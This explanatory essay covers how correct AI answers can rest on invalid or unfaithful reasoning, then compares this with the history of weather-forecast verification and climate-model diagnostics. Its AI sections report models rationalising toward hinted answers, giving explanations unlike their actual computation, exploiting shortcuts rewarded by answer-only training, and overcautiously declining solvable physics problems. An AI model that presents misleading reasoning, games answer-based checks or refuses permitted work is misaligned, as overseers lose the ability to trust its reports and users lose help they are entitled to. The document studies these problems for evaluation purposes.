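# Detecting correct AI answers that rest on wrong reasoning

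## What it means for a correct answer to rest on wrong reasoning

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out several steps of reasoning before an answer, but people who test them usually grade only the answer. A correct answer therefore gets the same grade even if it came from an invalid argument or from a process quite unlike the written reasoning.

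In a well-known case from school arithmetic, a pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both 6s and gets 1/4, which is correct. The pupil then simplifies 17/74 by crossing out both 7s and gets 1/4 again, which is wrong, because 17/74 is about 0.23. Crossing out digits is not division, because the 6 in 16 stands for six units and the 6 in 64 stands for six tens.

Apart from trivial cases, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98 are the only other fractions below one with a two-digit numerator and denominator for which this method gives the right result. A pupil using it would get full marks on a test containing only those four fractions. The teacher could find the error by reading the pupil's working or by setting 17/74, for which the method fails. Researchers use both kinds of check on language models, and they can also measure and alter what happens inside the model.

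### Training that rewards the answer

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible word, or part of a word, is to come next. To produce a reply, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. In 2022, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers found that models did better on simple logic and maths problems when the prompt included examples of written-out reasoning, or just told the model to think step by step. The reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer is its *chain of thought*. A *reasoning model* is a language model that developers have trained further so that it writes a chain of thought without being told to. The first was OpenAI's o1, from 2024.

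Much of this further training is *outcome supervision*, training or scoring a model by its final answer alone. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an unusually pure case, a model named R1-Zero. The model produced 16 solutions to each question. On maths problems, a program compared the final answer with the answer key, and training then made the successful solutions more likely and the others less likely. The only other reward was for putting the reasoning between the required tags, whatever that reasoning said. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with this training. The same training would also have given full reward to a solution that reduced 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6s, an invalid method that happens to give the right answer.

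There is a respectable argument that this matters less than it seems. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, assume that a valid chain of thought leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$, an invalid one with a lower probability $\beta$. Let $p$ be the share of valid chains among the model's attempts at a question. Training of DeepSeek's kind takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$. In a large group, the average push on valid chains is then

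$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

which is positive, and the average push on invalid chains is $-p(\alpha-\beta)/\sigma$, which is negative. Valid reasoning should spread even though nobody rewards it directly.

With $p=0.5$, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.3$, the average push is about +0.61 for valid chains and −0.61 for invalid ones. But an invalid chain that happens to reach the right answer receives +0.82, the same as a valid chain with the right answer. The signs of the averages also depend on $\alpha$ being larger than $\beta$. On a question where a trick is more reliable than the model's own attempt to work out the answer, the signs reverse and training favours the trick.

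In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) studied whether the answer depends on the written reasoning at all. They trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only its answers, then cut its reasoning short at various points to see whether the answer changed. Training raised accuracy, but on 19 of the 40 tasks it also made the answer depend less on the reasoning. This does not contradict Wen and colleagues, who studied the quality of the reasoning, because a model could produce better reasoning and still depend on it less.

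### Correctness, validity and faithfulness

An evaluator with a question, a chain of thought and a final answer can ask whether the answer is correct, whether the written argument is valid, and whether the argument is faithful to the process that produced the answer. Here, an argument is *valid* if its steps are true and together establish the answer. It is *faithful* if it reflects the actual process, whether or not that process is sound. A valid argument guarantees a correct answer, but no other property on this list guarantees another. For example, the pupil who writes "I crossed out the 6s" has faithfully described an invalid method.

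Checking an answer is easier than checking the reasoning behind it, but answer keys can contain mistakes. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems for AI systems, and judged 16 of the reference answers wrong or physically defective.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an invalid argument with a right answer. A model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle. It calculates the hypotenuse as 16, when the true length is 13. A few lines later it adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides and gets the right total. Anyone who followed the written steps literally would have got a different total.

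Reasoning can be wrong even when the answer follows from it. "All planets are gas giants; Jupiter is a planet; so Jupiter is a gas giant" reaches a true conclusion by good logic from a false premise. This argument would pass the test used in *Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025), which removed the final answer from a model's reasoning and asked a reader which option the remaining text supported.

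The opposite difficulty is that a solution can contain a false step that the answer doesn't depend on. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 solutions with a correct answer and at least one false step, but the argument for the answer itself failed in only two. In the others, for example, the false claim was a side remark or the model corrected it before the end. Anyone who quotes a rate of "flawed reasoning" needs to say which of these cases they counted.

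Faithfulness is harder to judge, because a reader cannot determine it from the explanation alone. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) with separating it from plausibility, which is whether people find an explanation satisfying. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses the analogy of a student who receives a note with the answer just before an exam. If the student writes out a derivation and doesn't mention the note, the derivation may be flawless, but it is still not an honest account of where the answer came from.

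Models can produce a valid argument after the answer is already fixed, even with no note. For example, a model can correctly argue that the claim "Napoleon telephoned his generals at Waterloo" contains an anachronism, because the battle was in 1815 and the telephone came decades later, even if it settled on that answer before writing the argument. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, put questions of this type to five small models and recorded their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, just before the chain of thought began. They could predict the eventual answer from the activations almost perfectly. The prediction was much weaker on logical deduction, where writing out the steps helped the models most. The answers were not completely fixed, though, since more than half of the correct answers about anachronisms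 flipped when they swapped in a misleading chain of thought. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, report a similar split in much larger reasoning models, which settle on an answer early for easy factual questions and keep writing.

A description can also be unfaithful while the process behind it is reliable. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers followed the computation by which a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum and another works out its last digit. An estimate that is off by no more than four, combined with a correct last digit, leaves only one possible sum, so there is nothing wrong with the method. Yet when a user asks how it got 95, the model describes the schoolbook procedure of carrying the 1. (This is an explanation on request, after the answer, and so not strictly a chain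 of thought.)

A *wrongly reasoned correct answer* is a correct answer whose written argument is invalid, or that was actually produced by an unreliable shortcut. The triangle answer fits this definition, but the sum of 36 and 59 does not, even though its explanation is false. The Napoleon answer fits if the early verdict came from a habit of answering "anachronism" whenever a telephone appears, but not if it came from good knowledge of dates.

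### How a wrong argument reaches a right answer

The simplest way to reach a correct answer without sound reasoning is to guess. Guessing works a quarter of the time on a four-option test, and it can work on open questions if the answer is coarse enough, such as a direction or a count. One question in Yeadon and colleagues' set asked whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model reasoned about amplitude instead, but its answer was correct because both go down. Another question asked how many of a set of physical quantities lie below 14. The model wrongly took two of them to be equal, but they are roughly 11.79 and 11.85, so its count was still correct.

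A model can also get the right answer from memory. The question, or one very like it, may have been in the training data, and the model can reproduce the answer regardless of the working it shows. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version in chemistry, where a model names a likely compound and confirms that it fits the evidence without ruling out the alternatives.

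A *shortcut* gives the right answer on the test items without using the ability that the test is meant to measure. Whether a method is a shortcut depends on how it is used. Ren and colleagues accept trying out candidate answers where that is a recognised method and the check is conclusive, but object when it replaces a derivation. In their leading example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested the odd numbers nearby until a run of primes matched. They count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so a match proves the answer. The search is therefore a valid argument even though it is a shortcut on this test, and it would work on any problem of the same form.

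*Compensating errors* are two or more errors that cancel, as when one item on a bill is two pounds too high, another two pounds too low, and the total is right. (Nothing cancels in the triangle example. The correct value simply turns up.)

In rationalisation, the model starts with an answer and builds steps that lead to it. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer is 4. Measurements inside the model showed it working backwards from the hint to an intermediate value of 0.8 that would produce that answer. If such a hint is right, the answer is right too, and the derivation may look no different from a real one. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) documents models rationalising without a hint, using subtly illogical steps to make a speculative answer to a hard maths problem look rigorously proven.

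### Counting a judge's mistakes

Somebody has to decide which solutions are flawed. That *judge* may be a person or another model, and it can miss a flaw or see one that is not there. *Recall* is the share of truly flawed solutions that the judge flags. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound solutions that it wrongly flags. Ren and colleagues compared a panel of language models with the verdicts of scientists on 293 solutions to hard problems:

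| | Panel flags it | Panel passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts found a shortcut | 63 | 40 | 103 |
| Experts found none | 32 | 158 | 190 |

Recall is 63/103 (61%), and the false alarm rate is 32/190 (17%). Both figures are needed to assess a judge, because one that flags every answer has perfect recall but also a 100% false alarm rate.

The panel flagged 95 solutions (32%) and the experts flagged 103 (35%). These rates are close because the panel's 40 misses and 32 false alarms nearly cancel, even though together they make 72 errors. The rates would be further apart on a set where only 5% of solutions were flawed. With the same recall and false alarm rate, the panel would flag 19% of that set.

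### Whether the reasoning matters if the answer is right

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to discount it because of how they do it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raises a good precedent for this view in the same essay. AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the structure of proteins, works even though it relies on statistical associations that nobody can spell out. Bubeck's view is correct when someone can easily check each answer. If six primes multiply to the given number, it doesn't matter how the model found them.

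Most answers are never checked. People use test scores to predict how a model will do on questions without an answer key, and the prediction fails if the model's method works only on the test. The dispute therefore depends on whether flawed reasoning on one question predicts failure on others, which can be measured. The best experiment would take correct answers to equally difficult questions, some reached by sound reasoning and some by flawed reasoning, and give the model a variant of each question. For example, a model that reduced 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the 6s could be given 17/74, where cancelling the 7s gives a wrong answer. If the model failed equally often on both groups of variants, that would support the objection that flawed reasoning doesn't matter when the answer is correct. The questions must be equally difficult because hard questions produce more bad reasoning and more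 failures anyway. Experiments with altered problems come closest to this design.

Ren and colleagues told three models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline to answer. Under the strictest instructions, the share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the models declined 22.5% of the questions. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts also fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Apparently the models could not legitimately derive most of the answers they had been reaching through shortcuts, so the original score overstated their ability to derive answers. Some of the refusals were overcautious, especially in physics, where the models gave up on problems they could solve. Because the questions stayed the same, the experiment does not show whether the shortcuts would have failed on other questions.

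Unfaithfulness alone is a weaker reason to expect failure, as the sum of 36 and 59 shows. It matters most to the many people who read the chain of thought to find out why a system did something or to catch it misbehaving. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers that work with chains of thought, and estimate that 217 of them base a central claim on the written reasoning accurately describing how the model works.

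## Evidence from scores: how weather forecasting moved beyond a single number

Meteorologists argued about misleading scores more than a century before anyone graded a language model. The first big dispute in *forecast verification*, the comparison of forecasts with what later happened, was about a set of tornado forecasts that were 96.6% correct.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

From March to May 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast twice a day whether conditions favoured tornadoes in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. He worked from maps of surface weather, and most of his forecasts covered a period of eight hours. A tornado forecast counted as correct if a funnel-shaped cloud passed clearly within the district in that time. Finley published the percentage of correct forecasts by district and month. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*,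 puts all the results into one table:

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 occasions out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert pointed out that someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%.

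Accuracy is a poor guide here because it mostly reflects the 2,680 correct forecasts of "no tornado", most of which were easy. The *hit rate*, which is the same quantity as a judge's recall, is the share of tornado occasions that were forecast. Finley's was 28/51, or 55%, while someone who always forecasts "no tornado" has a hit rate of zero. Finley's false alarm rate was only 72/2,752, or 2.6%, even though 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms. The rate is so low because it divides the false alarms by all the occasions without a tornado rather than by the number of tornado forecasts.

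Still, the forecasts had some skill. If Finley had made his 100 tornado forecasts at random, about 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 of them would have coincided with a tornado, but 28 did. Gilbert also thought the forecasts had some skill. In a passage that Halbert (2021) reproduces in *Library Series*, he says that Finley's work shows encouraging progress and that he objects only to counting rare and common events as equally hard to predict.

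### What the critics proposed

Gilbert's remedy was to leave out the correct forecasts of "no tornado" and subtract the hits expected by chance. There were 28 + 72 + 23 = 123 occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed, so his score is

$$\frac{28-1.8}{123-1.8}=0.216.$$

The logician and philosopher C. S. Peirce took a different route in the same year. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made a fraction $i$ of the forecasts and that a random device, which says "tornado" with some fixed probability $r$, had made the rest. The hit rate would then be $i+(1-i)r$, since the infallible forecaster catches every tornado and the device catches a share $r$ of those left to it. The false alarm rate would be $(1-i)r$, since only the device raises false alarms. Subtracting one from the other leaves $i$:

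$$i=\frac{28}{51}-\frac{72}{2752}=0.549-0.026=0.523.$$

Both scores give zero to someone who always forecasts "no tornado", as they should. But their values for Finley's forecasts differ by a factor of more than two, and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle added two more measures that came to 0.142 and 0.355. All four values are calculated correctly. The 72 false alarms barely lower Peirce's score, because it divides them by the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, while Gilbert's sets them against 28 hits. Which score is better depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed tornado, which the table doesn't show.

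Wladimir Köppen, writing in Germany, concluded that no single number could properly express the worth of a prediction, and preferred to compare the weather that followed different forecasts. According to Murphy, Köppen did this for month-ahead and daily temperature forecasts made for Hamburg in the summer of 1883. Cold weather followed 50% of the month-ahead forecasts of warm weather and 54% of those of cold weather, so it was almost equally likely after either forecast. For daily forecasts, the corresponding figures were 8% and 95%. The American meteorologist H. H. Clayton also recommended publishing the whole table of forecasts and outcomes, because it shows which kinds of weather a forecaster gets wrong.

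The observations were also a problem, because nobody could be sure of having heard about every tornado. Hazen complained in *Verification of Tornado Predictions* that a tornado five miles outside the forecast district counted twice against the forecaster, as both a false alarm and a miss. Finley's forecasts for June 1885 scored 15% by a method that Hazen attributed to Gilbert, but the same forecasts scored 49% when Hazen gave partial credit for near misses.

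### The joint distribution

A century later, *A general framework for forecast verification* (Murphy and Winkler, 1987) turned the preference for whole tables into a general method. The *joint distribution* of forecasts $f$ and their matching observations $x$, written $p(f,x)$, gives the relative frequency of every combination of the two. For Finley's forecasts, it consists of the four inner cells of the table, each divided by 2,803: 0.010, 0.026, 0.008 and 0.956. The joint distribution contains all the information about forecast quality in the forecasts and observations, except for patterns over time. Accuracy, the hit rate and the scores of the 1880s are all summaries of it.

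The joint distribution can be split into two factors in two ways:

$$p(f,x)=p(x\mid f)\,p(f)=p(f\mid x)\,p(x).$$

The first version, the *calibration-refinement factorisation*, starts from the forecasts. $p(f)$ is how often the forecaster issues each forecast, and $p(x\mid f)$ is how often each kind of weather follows it. Finley forecast a tornado 3.6% of the time. A tornado followed 28% of those forecasts and 0.9% of his forecasts of "no tornado". People who have just heard a forecast and must decide what to do need to know $p(x\mid f)$.

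The second version, the *likelihood-base rate factorisation*, starts from the weather. Here $p(x)$ is how common each kind of weather is, and $p(f\mid x)$ is how often the forecaster issued each forecast before it. Tornadoes occurred on 1.8% of occasions. Finley had forecast a tornado on 55% of those occasions (his hit rate) and on 2.6% of the others (his false alarm rate). This version keeps the rarity of tornadoes separate from the forecaster's ability to distinguish the two situations. If tornadoes were ten times as common and Finley's two rates stayed the same, a tornado would follow 82% of his tornado forecasts instead of 28%, although he would be no better at recognising the conditions for one.

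*A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification* (Brooks and Doswell, 1996) shows how much a summary score can leave out. It compares the local forecast office's predictions of the high temperature in Oklahoma City on 590 days with predictions from statistical methods based on computer models. The best automatic forecast, which combined two others by averaging them, was off by 3.04°F on average. The office was off by 2.80°F on average, a difference few people would notice.

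Brooks and Doswell then tabulated forecast changes from the previous day's high against the changes that occurred. The automatic forecast predicted a drop of at least 18°F on 16 days and was right every time, so its warnings of sharp cooling look excellent by $p(x\mid f)$. But there were 30 such drops, so it missed 14, which is visible only in $p(f\mid x)$. The human forecasters were also right every time they predicted such a drop, and they predicted 21 of the 30. Their advantage was concentrated on a few days when the temperature changed sharply and the forecast mattered most, and the average over 590 days had almost hidden it.

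### Splitting the Brier score

Many modern forecasts are probabilities, such as a 70% chance of rain. The usual score for them comes from Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. Set $x=1$ if the event happens and $x=0$ if it does not. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome,

$$BS=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(f_t-x_t)^2,$$

so lower is better. A forecast of 70% adds 0.09 to the sum if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

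In 1973 Murphy showed that this score is the sum of three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Group the forecasts by the probability stated. Let $n_k$ be the number of times the forecaster stated the probability $f_k$, let $\bar{x}_k$ be how often the event then happened, and let $\bar{x}$ be how often it happened overall. Then

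$$BS=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{x}_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{x}_k-\bar{x})^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

*Reliability* measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies. Despite the name, a small value is good. It is zero if every stated probability matches the actual frequency, so that rain follows 70% of the forecasts of 70%, for example. *Resolution* measures how well the forecasts sort the days into groups with different outcomes, and a large value is good. *Uncertainty* depends only on the weather and is largest when the event happens half the time.

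As an example, take two forecasters over the same 40 days, 20 of them wet:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 50% every day | 100% on 20 days, 0% on 20 days |
| Wet days | 20 of 40 | 15 of the first 20, 5 of the other 20 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A's probabilities are exactly right on average, but they don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. B can tell wet days from dry ones fairly well but is far too confident. If B said 75% and 25% instead of 100% and 0%, its reliability term would fall to zero and its score would improve to 0.1875. A can improve only with information about the individual days. Neither is yet useful by the test in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), which requires the resolution to be larger than the reliability term.

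Each part can mislead if used as a score on its own. Foster and Hart (2022) point out that a forecaster can always make the reliability term (they call it the calibration score) as small as they like, so it does not identify expertise. Forecaster A does so knowing only the average frequency of rain. Resolution does not measure whether forecasts point in the right direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), which applies the same decomposition to machine-learning classifiers, notes that a classifier that is always wrong has the maximum resolution. If a forecaster says 0% before every wet day and 100% before every dry one, the forecasts contain perfect information for anyone who knows to reverse them, but the reliability term and the Brier score are both 1.

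These three parts come from the first factorisation, since they group the days by forecast. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, also sets out the decomposition that groups the days by outcome:

$$BS=\operatorname{Var}(f)-\operatorname{Var}\big(E[f\mid x]\big)+E\big[(E[f\mid x]-x)^2\big].$$

The first term is how much the forecasts vary. The second is *discrimination*, how much the average forecast before the event differs from the average before a non-event. The third is the squared distance between those averages and the outcomes. B's forecasts averaged 75% before wet days and 25% before dry days, and its three terms are 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0625. A's forecasts averaged 50% before both, and its terms are 0, 0 and 0.25.

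This kind of analysis can identify specific strengths and weaknesses in real forecasts. In *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, Murphy and Winkler (1992) applied it to rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service. The forecasts were fairly well calibrated and unbiased, and they had skill, but they somewhat lacked resolution and discrimination. The forecasters resembled A more than B, because they mostly needed to distinguish better between days, and adjusting their stated probabilities would have helped little.

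### The cost of more detail

A full table needs far more data than a single score. With $I$ possible forecasts and $K$ possible observations, the table has $IK$ cells. The frequencies must add up to one, so the evaluator has to estimate $IK-1$ numbers, a count Murphy called the *dimensionality* of the problem. Finley's table has a dimensionality of three. Comparing two forecasting systems on the same occasions raises the dimensionality to $IJK-1$, where $J$ is the number of possible forecasts from the second system. For cloud cover in tenths, the observation and both forecasts each have 11 possible values, so the dimensionality is 1,330.

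The temperature changes in Oklahoma City covered 73 whole degrees. Describing one system fully would have required 5,328 numbers, and comparing two fully would have required 389,016, but there were only 590 days of data. Brooks and Doswell grouped the changes into 11 bins, mostly five degrees wide, and looked at one system at a time. That left 120 numbers per system, with about five days of data for each number. The interesting cells also have the fewest days. The drops of at least 18°F come from 30 days, so the office's lead of 21 to 16 is a difference of only five days. Brooks and Doswell warn about small samples.

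In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show that if the probabilities within a bin differ, the three parts no longer add up to the Brier score and two more terms are needed. In their example of Pacific sea surface temperature forecasts, the sum of the three parts was up to 25% too high with only a few bins.

Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. Suppose a forecaster draws a random probability each day and never repeats one. If each bin contains only one day, the event's observed frequency in that bin is either 0 or 1, so the computed resolution is at its maximum even though the forecasts contain no information. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* makes the general point that components computed from a finite sample overstate how good the forecasts could be after recalibration. An evaluator who breaks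 up a score may therefore mistake noise for patterns, and the risk grows with the number of pieces.

### What a table of outcomes cannot show

Even with unlimited data, the table would not show how the forecasts were made. Peirce assumed that two forecasting methods are equally successful if, in the long run, they fill the four cells of the table with the same frequencies. That is reasonable for judging past results, but it leaves no way to tell such methods apart. In his own derivation, Finley's table is what one would expect if an infallible forecaster had made 52% of the forecasts and a random device, saying "tornado" about once in 18 times, had made the rest. Finley did not make his forecasts this way, but no calculation on the table could rule it out.

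A forecaster can appear skilful even without knowing anything about the day's weather. For example, a forecaster might predict a tornado 1,000 times in a region where tornadoes occur on 50 of those occasions. The same forecaster might predict "no tornado" 1,000 times in a region where a tornado occurs once. Together, these forecasts have 50 hits, 1 miss, 950 false alarms and 999 correct forecasts of "no tornado". Peirce's score for the combined forecasts is 0.49, close to Finley's 0.52, but the score within each region is zero. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by an international working group of meteorologists, warns that pooling unlike samples can exaggerate skill in this way. Halbert suspects, but has not calculated, that Finley did no better than a forecast based on where and when tornadoes usually occur.

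In this case an evaluator could expose the trick by making a separate table for each region. That requires thinking of the right way to divide the data and having enough of it, which brings back the problem of dimensionality. It also fails if the shortcut works throughout the sample. The pupil who cancels digits gets the right answer on all four fractions for which cancelling works, so no way of dividing those answers will reveal the method. *Diagnostic verification*, the evaluation of forecasts through their full joint distribution with the observations, can show where a forecaster fails but not whether a success came from the right mechanism, because its data include only the forecasts and the observations.

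In 1892 Hazen, a participant in the dispute over Finley, looked beyond outcomes and argued that an expert should verify a forecast from the weather map the forecaster had used, not from later maps. Most of his contemporaries who wrote on the subject preferred a quantitative and objective method, with good reason, since experts can disagree about what a map justified. The maps were at least available, whereas Brooks and Doswell note that evaluators typically have no access to forecasters' own judgments and so cannot check whether a forecast matched what the forecaster believed. With a computer model, evaluators can examine the simulated atmosphere, and meteorologists have developed process-oriented diagnostics to test whether a model reproduces a specific physical process.

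## Evidence from physical mechanisms: testing why a weather model is right

To predict tomorrow's rain, a computer model of the atmosphere also has to predict winds, temperatures and humidity around the globe, which meteorologists can measure separately. This lets them check whether the model reached a good forecast through realistic steps, which they cannot learn from the joint distribution of forecasts and observations.

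Traditional weather and climate models solve the equations of motion and heat for air and water on a grid, in short time steps. Clouds and other processes smaller than a grid cell need approximate formulas (*parameterisations*) with constants that developers can adjust. If developers adjust these constants until the simulated climate looks right overall, they may be offsetting one error with another.

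### Compensating errors in simulations of El Niño

El Niño is a warming of the eastern tropical Pacific that returns every few years and affects weather around the world. A leading theory describes it as a loop in which warm water in the east weakens the usual easterly winds along the equator. This deepens the layer of warm water in the east, so the water that wells up there is less cold and the surface warms further. The changed winds on either side of the equator also drive water away from it, which thins the warm layer along the whole equator, and the east cools again.

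Linz, Tziperman and MacMartin (2014), in *Process-based analysis of climate model ENSO simulations*, divided this loop into nine processes and measured each of them in five climate models, using simulations of 300 to 1,000 years. For each process they chose an input $x$ and an output $y$, such as sea temperature and wind, and calculated the *transfer function*

$$H(\omega)=\frac{\langle \tilde{x}^*(\omega)\,\tilde{y}(\omega)\rangle}{\langle \tilde{x}^*(\omega)\,\tilde{x}(\omega)\rangle}.$$

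Here $\tilde{x}(\omega)$ and $\tilde{y}(\omega)$ are the parts of the input and output that fluctuate at frequency $\omega$, the asterisk denotes the complex conjugate, and the angle brackets denote an average over many stretches of the simulation. The size of $H$ gives the strength of the response at that frequency, and its phase gives the delay. Averaging removes fluctuations in the output that are unrelated to the input.

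When the output of one process is the input of the next, their transfer functions multiply. Suppose in one model a degree of warming changes the winds by 2 units, and each unit of wind moves 3 units of water. In another model the two responses are 3 and 2. Both models move 6 units of water per degree, so comparing only temperature and water transport can't distinguish them.

Linz and colleagues found this pattern in two of the five models. These two models disagreed about how the winds beside the equator respond to warming in the east, and about how much water those winds move, but they agreed on how much water moves in response to the warming. At least one model must be wrong about each step. The observations cannot show which one is wrong, because they come from ocean buoys 10 to 15 degrees of longitude apart, cover only about 20 years and include few measurements of currents.

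Agreement between models is weak evidence too. In all five models, changes in the depth of the warm layer had a similar effect on surface temperature in the eastern Pacific. But on time scales longer than two years, the two variables changed in a different order in the models than in the buoy data.

An earlier experiment gives more direct evidence, because it corrected an error and watched what happened. MacMynowski and Tziperman (2010), in *Testing and improving ENSO models by process using transfer functions*, studied how the eastern Pacific responds to Kelvin waves, pulses that travel east along the equator and change the depth of the warm layer. They described the surface temperature $T$ by

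$$\frac{dT}{dt}=\mu K-\epsilon T,$$

where $K$ is the height of the arriving wave, $\mu$ is how strongly it warms the surface, and $\epsilon$ is how quickly the warming fades. In the buoy data $\mu$ was 0.08. In the Cane–Zebiak model, a simplified model of the tropical Pacific that produces fairly realistic El Niños, it was 0.19.

MacMynowski and Tziperman then weakened two processes in the model until its response to the waves matched the buoy measurements much better. The model stopped producing El Niños because any disturbance died away, whereas the uncorrected model had kept the cycle going by itself. Other errors must have been cancelling the excessive response to the waves. Adding random winds restored some variability, with a more realistic range of time scales, but the spatial pattern was no closer to observations. They did not conclude that random winds were what the model had been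 missing, since some other correction might have worked as well.

Developers face the same problem with the *Madden–Julian oscillation*, a large area of tropical rain that moves east along the equator over 30 to 60 days. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of Climate and Weather Forecasting Models*, by Maloney, Gettelman and colleagues, reports that changes that improve a model's simulation of this kind of variability often make its average climate worse, which an evaluator who looked only at the oscillation would miss.

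Compensating errors may do little harm as long as conditions stay the same. But climate models have to predict what happens with more greenhouse gas in the air, and two errors may not change by the same amount. A pupil who simplifies fractions by cancelling digits has the same problem when given a new fraction.

### From a physical hypothesis to a measurement

A *process-oriented diagnostic* tests whether a model reproduces a specific physical process that scientists believe it needs in order to simulate some phenomenon. Scientists start with a hypothesis about what controls the phenomenon, then choose measurable variables whose relationship should reflect that process. They calculate the relationship from observations and from the model's output, and compare the two.

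The hypothesis itself needs evidence. For example, one hypothesis holds that the Madden–Julian oscillation moves east because its winds carry moist air to one side of the rain and dry air to the other. If so, models with a realistic average pattern of moisture should simulate the movement better. Across about 25 models, Maloney and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.8 between how realistic a model's moisture pattern is and how well it simulates the movement. This supports the hypothesis, although models with realistic moisture may also have other things in common.

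Their diagnostic for *warm rain*, which forms in clouds without ice, shows the whole procedure. Low clouds reflect sunlight, and how easily they rain affects how much they reflect. Small droplets must collide and merge before they are heavy enough to fall, so clouds with small droplets should produce little rain, and rain should become more common as the droplets grow.

A radar on the CloudSat satellite records echoes from different heights in a cloud, and the echoes are stronger where the drops are larger. MODIS, another satellite instrument, measures the size of the droplets at the cloud top and how much light the cloud blocks. Scientists sort the clouds into three groups by droplet size (5–10, 10–15 and 15–20 micrometres) and tabulate how often each strength of echo occurs at each depth in the cloud. These tables give conditional distributions similar to Murphy and Winkler's, but the variables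 describe steps in the formation of rain instead of the forecast and the outcome.

In the satellite data, clouds change fairly steadily from dry to rainy as their droplets get larger. Scientists made the same tables from the output of several global models and found that the models tend to produce rain too easily, even when the droplets are small. They traced the error to the formula that converts cloud droplets into raindrops.

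Pollution particles affect how clouds form rain and reflect sunlight. With a more realistic rain process, this effect tends to cool the simulated climate too much, and the model no longer reproduces the temperature record of the past century or so. Maloney and colleagues infer that models contain compensating errors at a fundamental level. The earlier match with past temperatures apparently depended partly on rain that formed too easily.

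A model can also fail a diagnostic partly because the comparison is flawed. In one American climate model, AM4, average daily temperatures over land were fairly accurate, but in most places the afternoon maximum was 1 to 4°C too low, while the night-time minimum was about right or slightly too high. Weather stations measure temperature two metres above the ground, whereas the model's value is for two metres above a level about two-thirds of the way up the vegetation. Over a forest, the model's value is therefore for air much higher up, where days are cooler and nights are warmer. This explains some of the discrepancy, but at many stations the discrepancy was larger than the measured temperature difference between heights of two and nine metres, so the model probably had a real error as well.

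Even a sound diagnostic does not show how to repair the model. Neelin, Krasting and colleagues (2023) warn in *Process-Oriented Diagnostics Principles, Practice, Community Development, and Common Standards* that there can be a substantial gap between finding an unrealistic relationship and knowing which formula to change. They recommend combining diagnostics with experiments that vary the model's physics, and including model builders in the groups that design the tests. The Cane–Zebiak experiment illustrates the difficulty, since the data justified the correction to one process but the correction still ruined the simulation.

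### Weather models without physical equations

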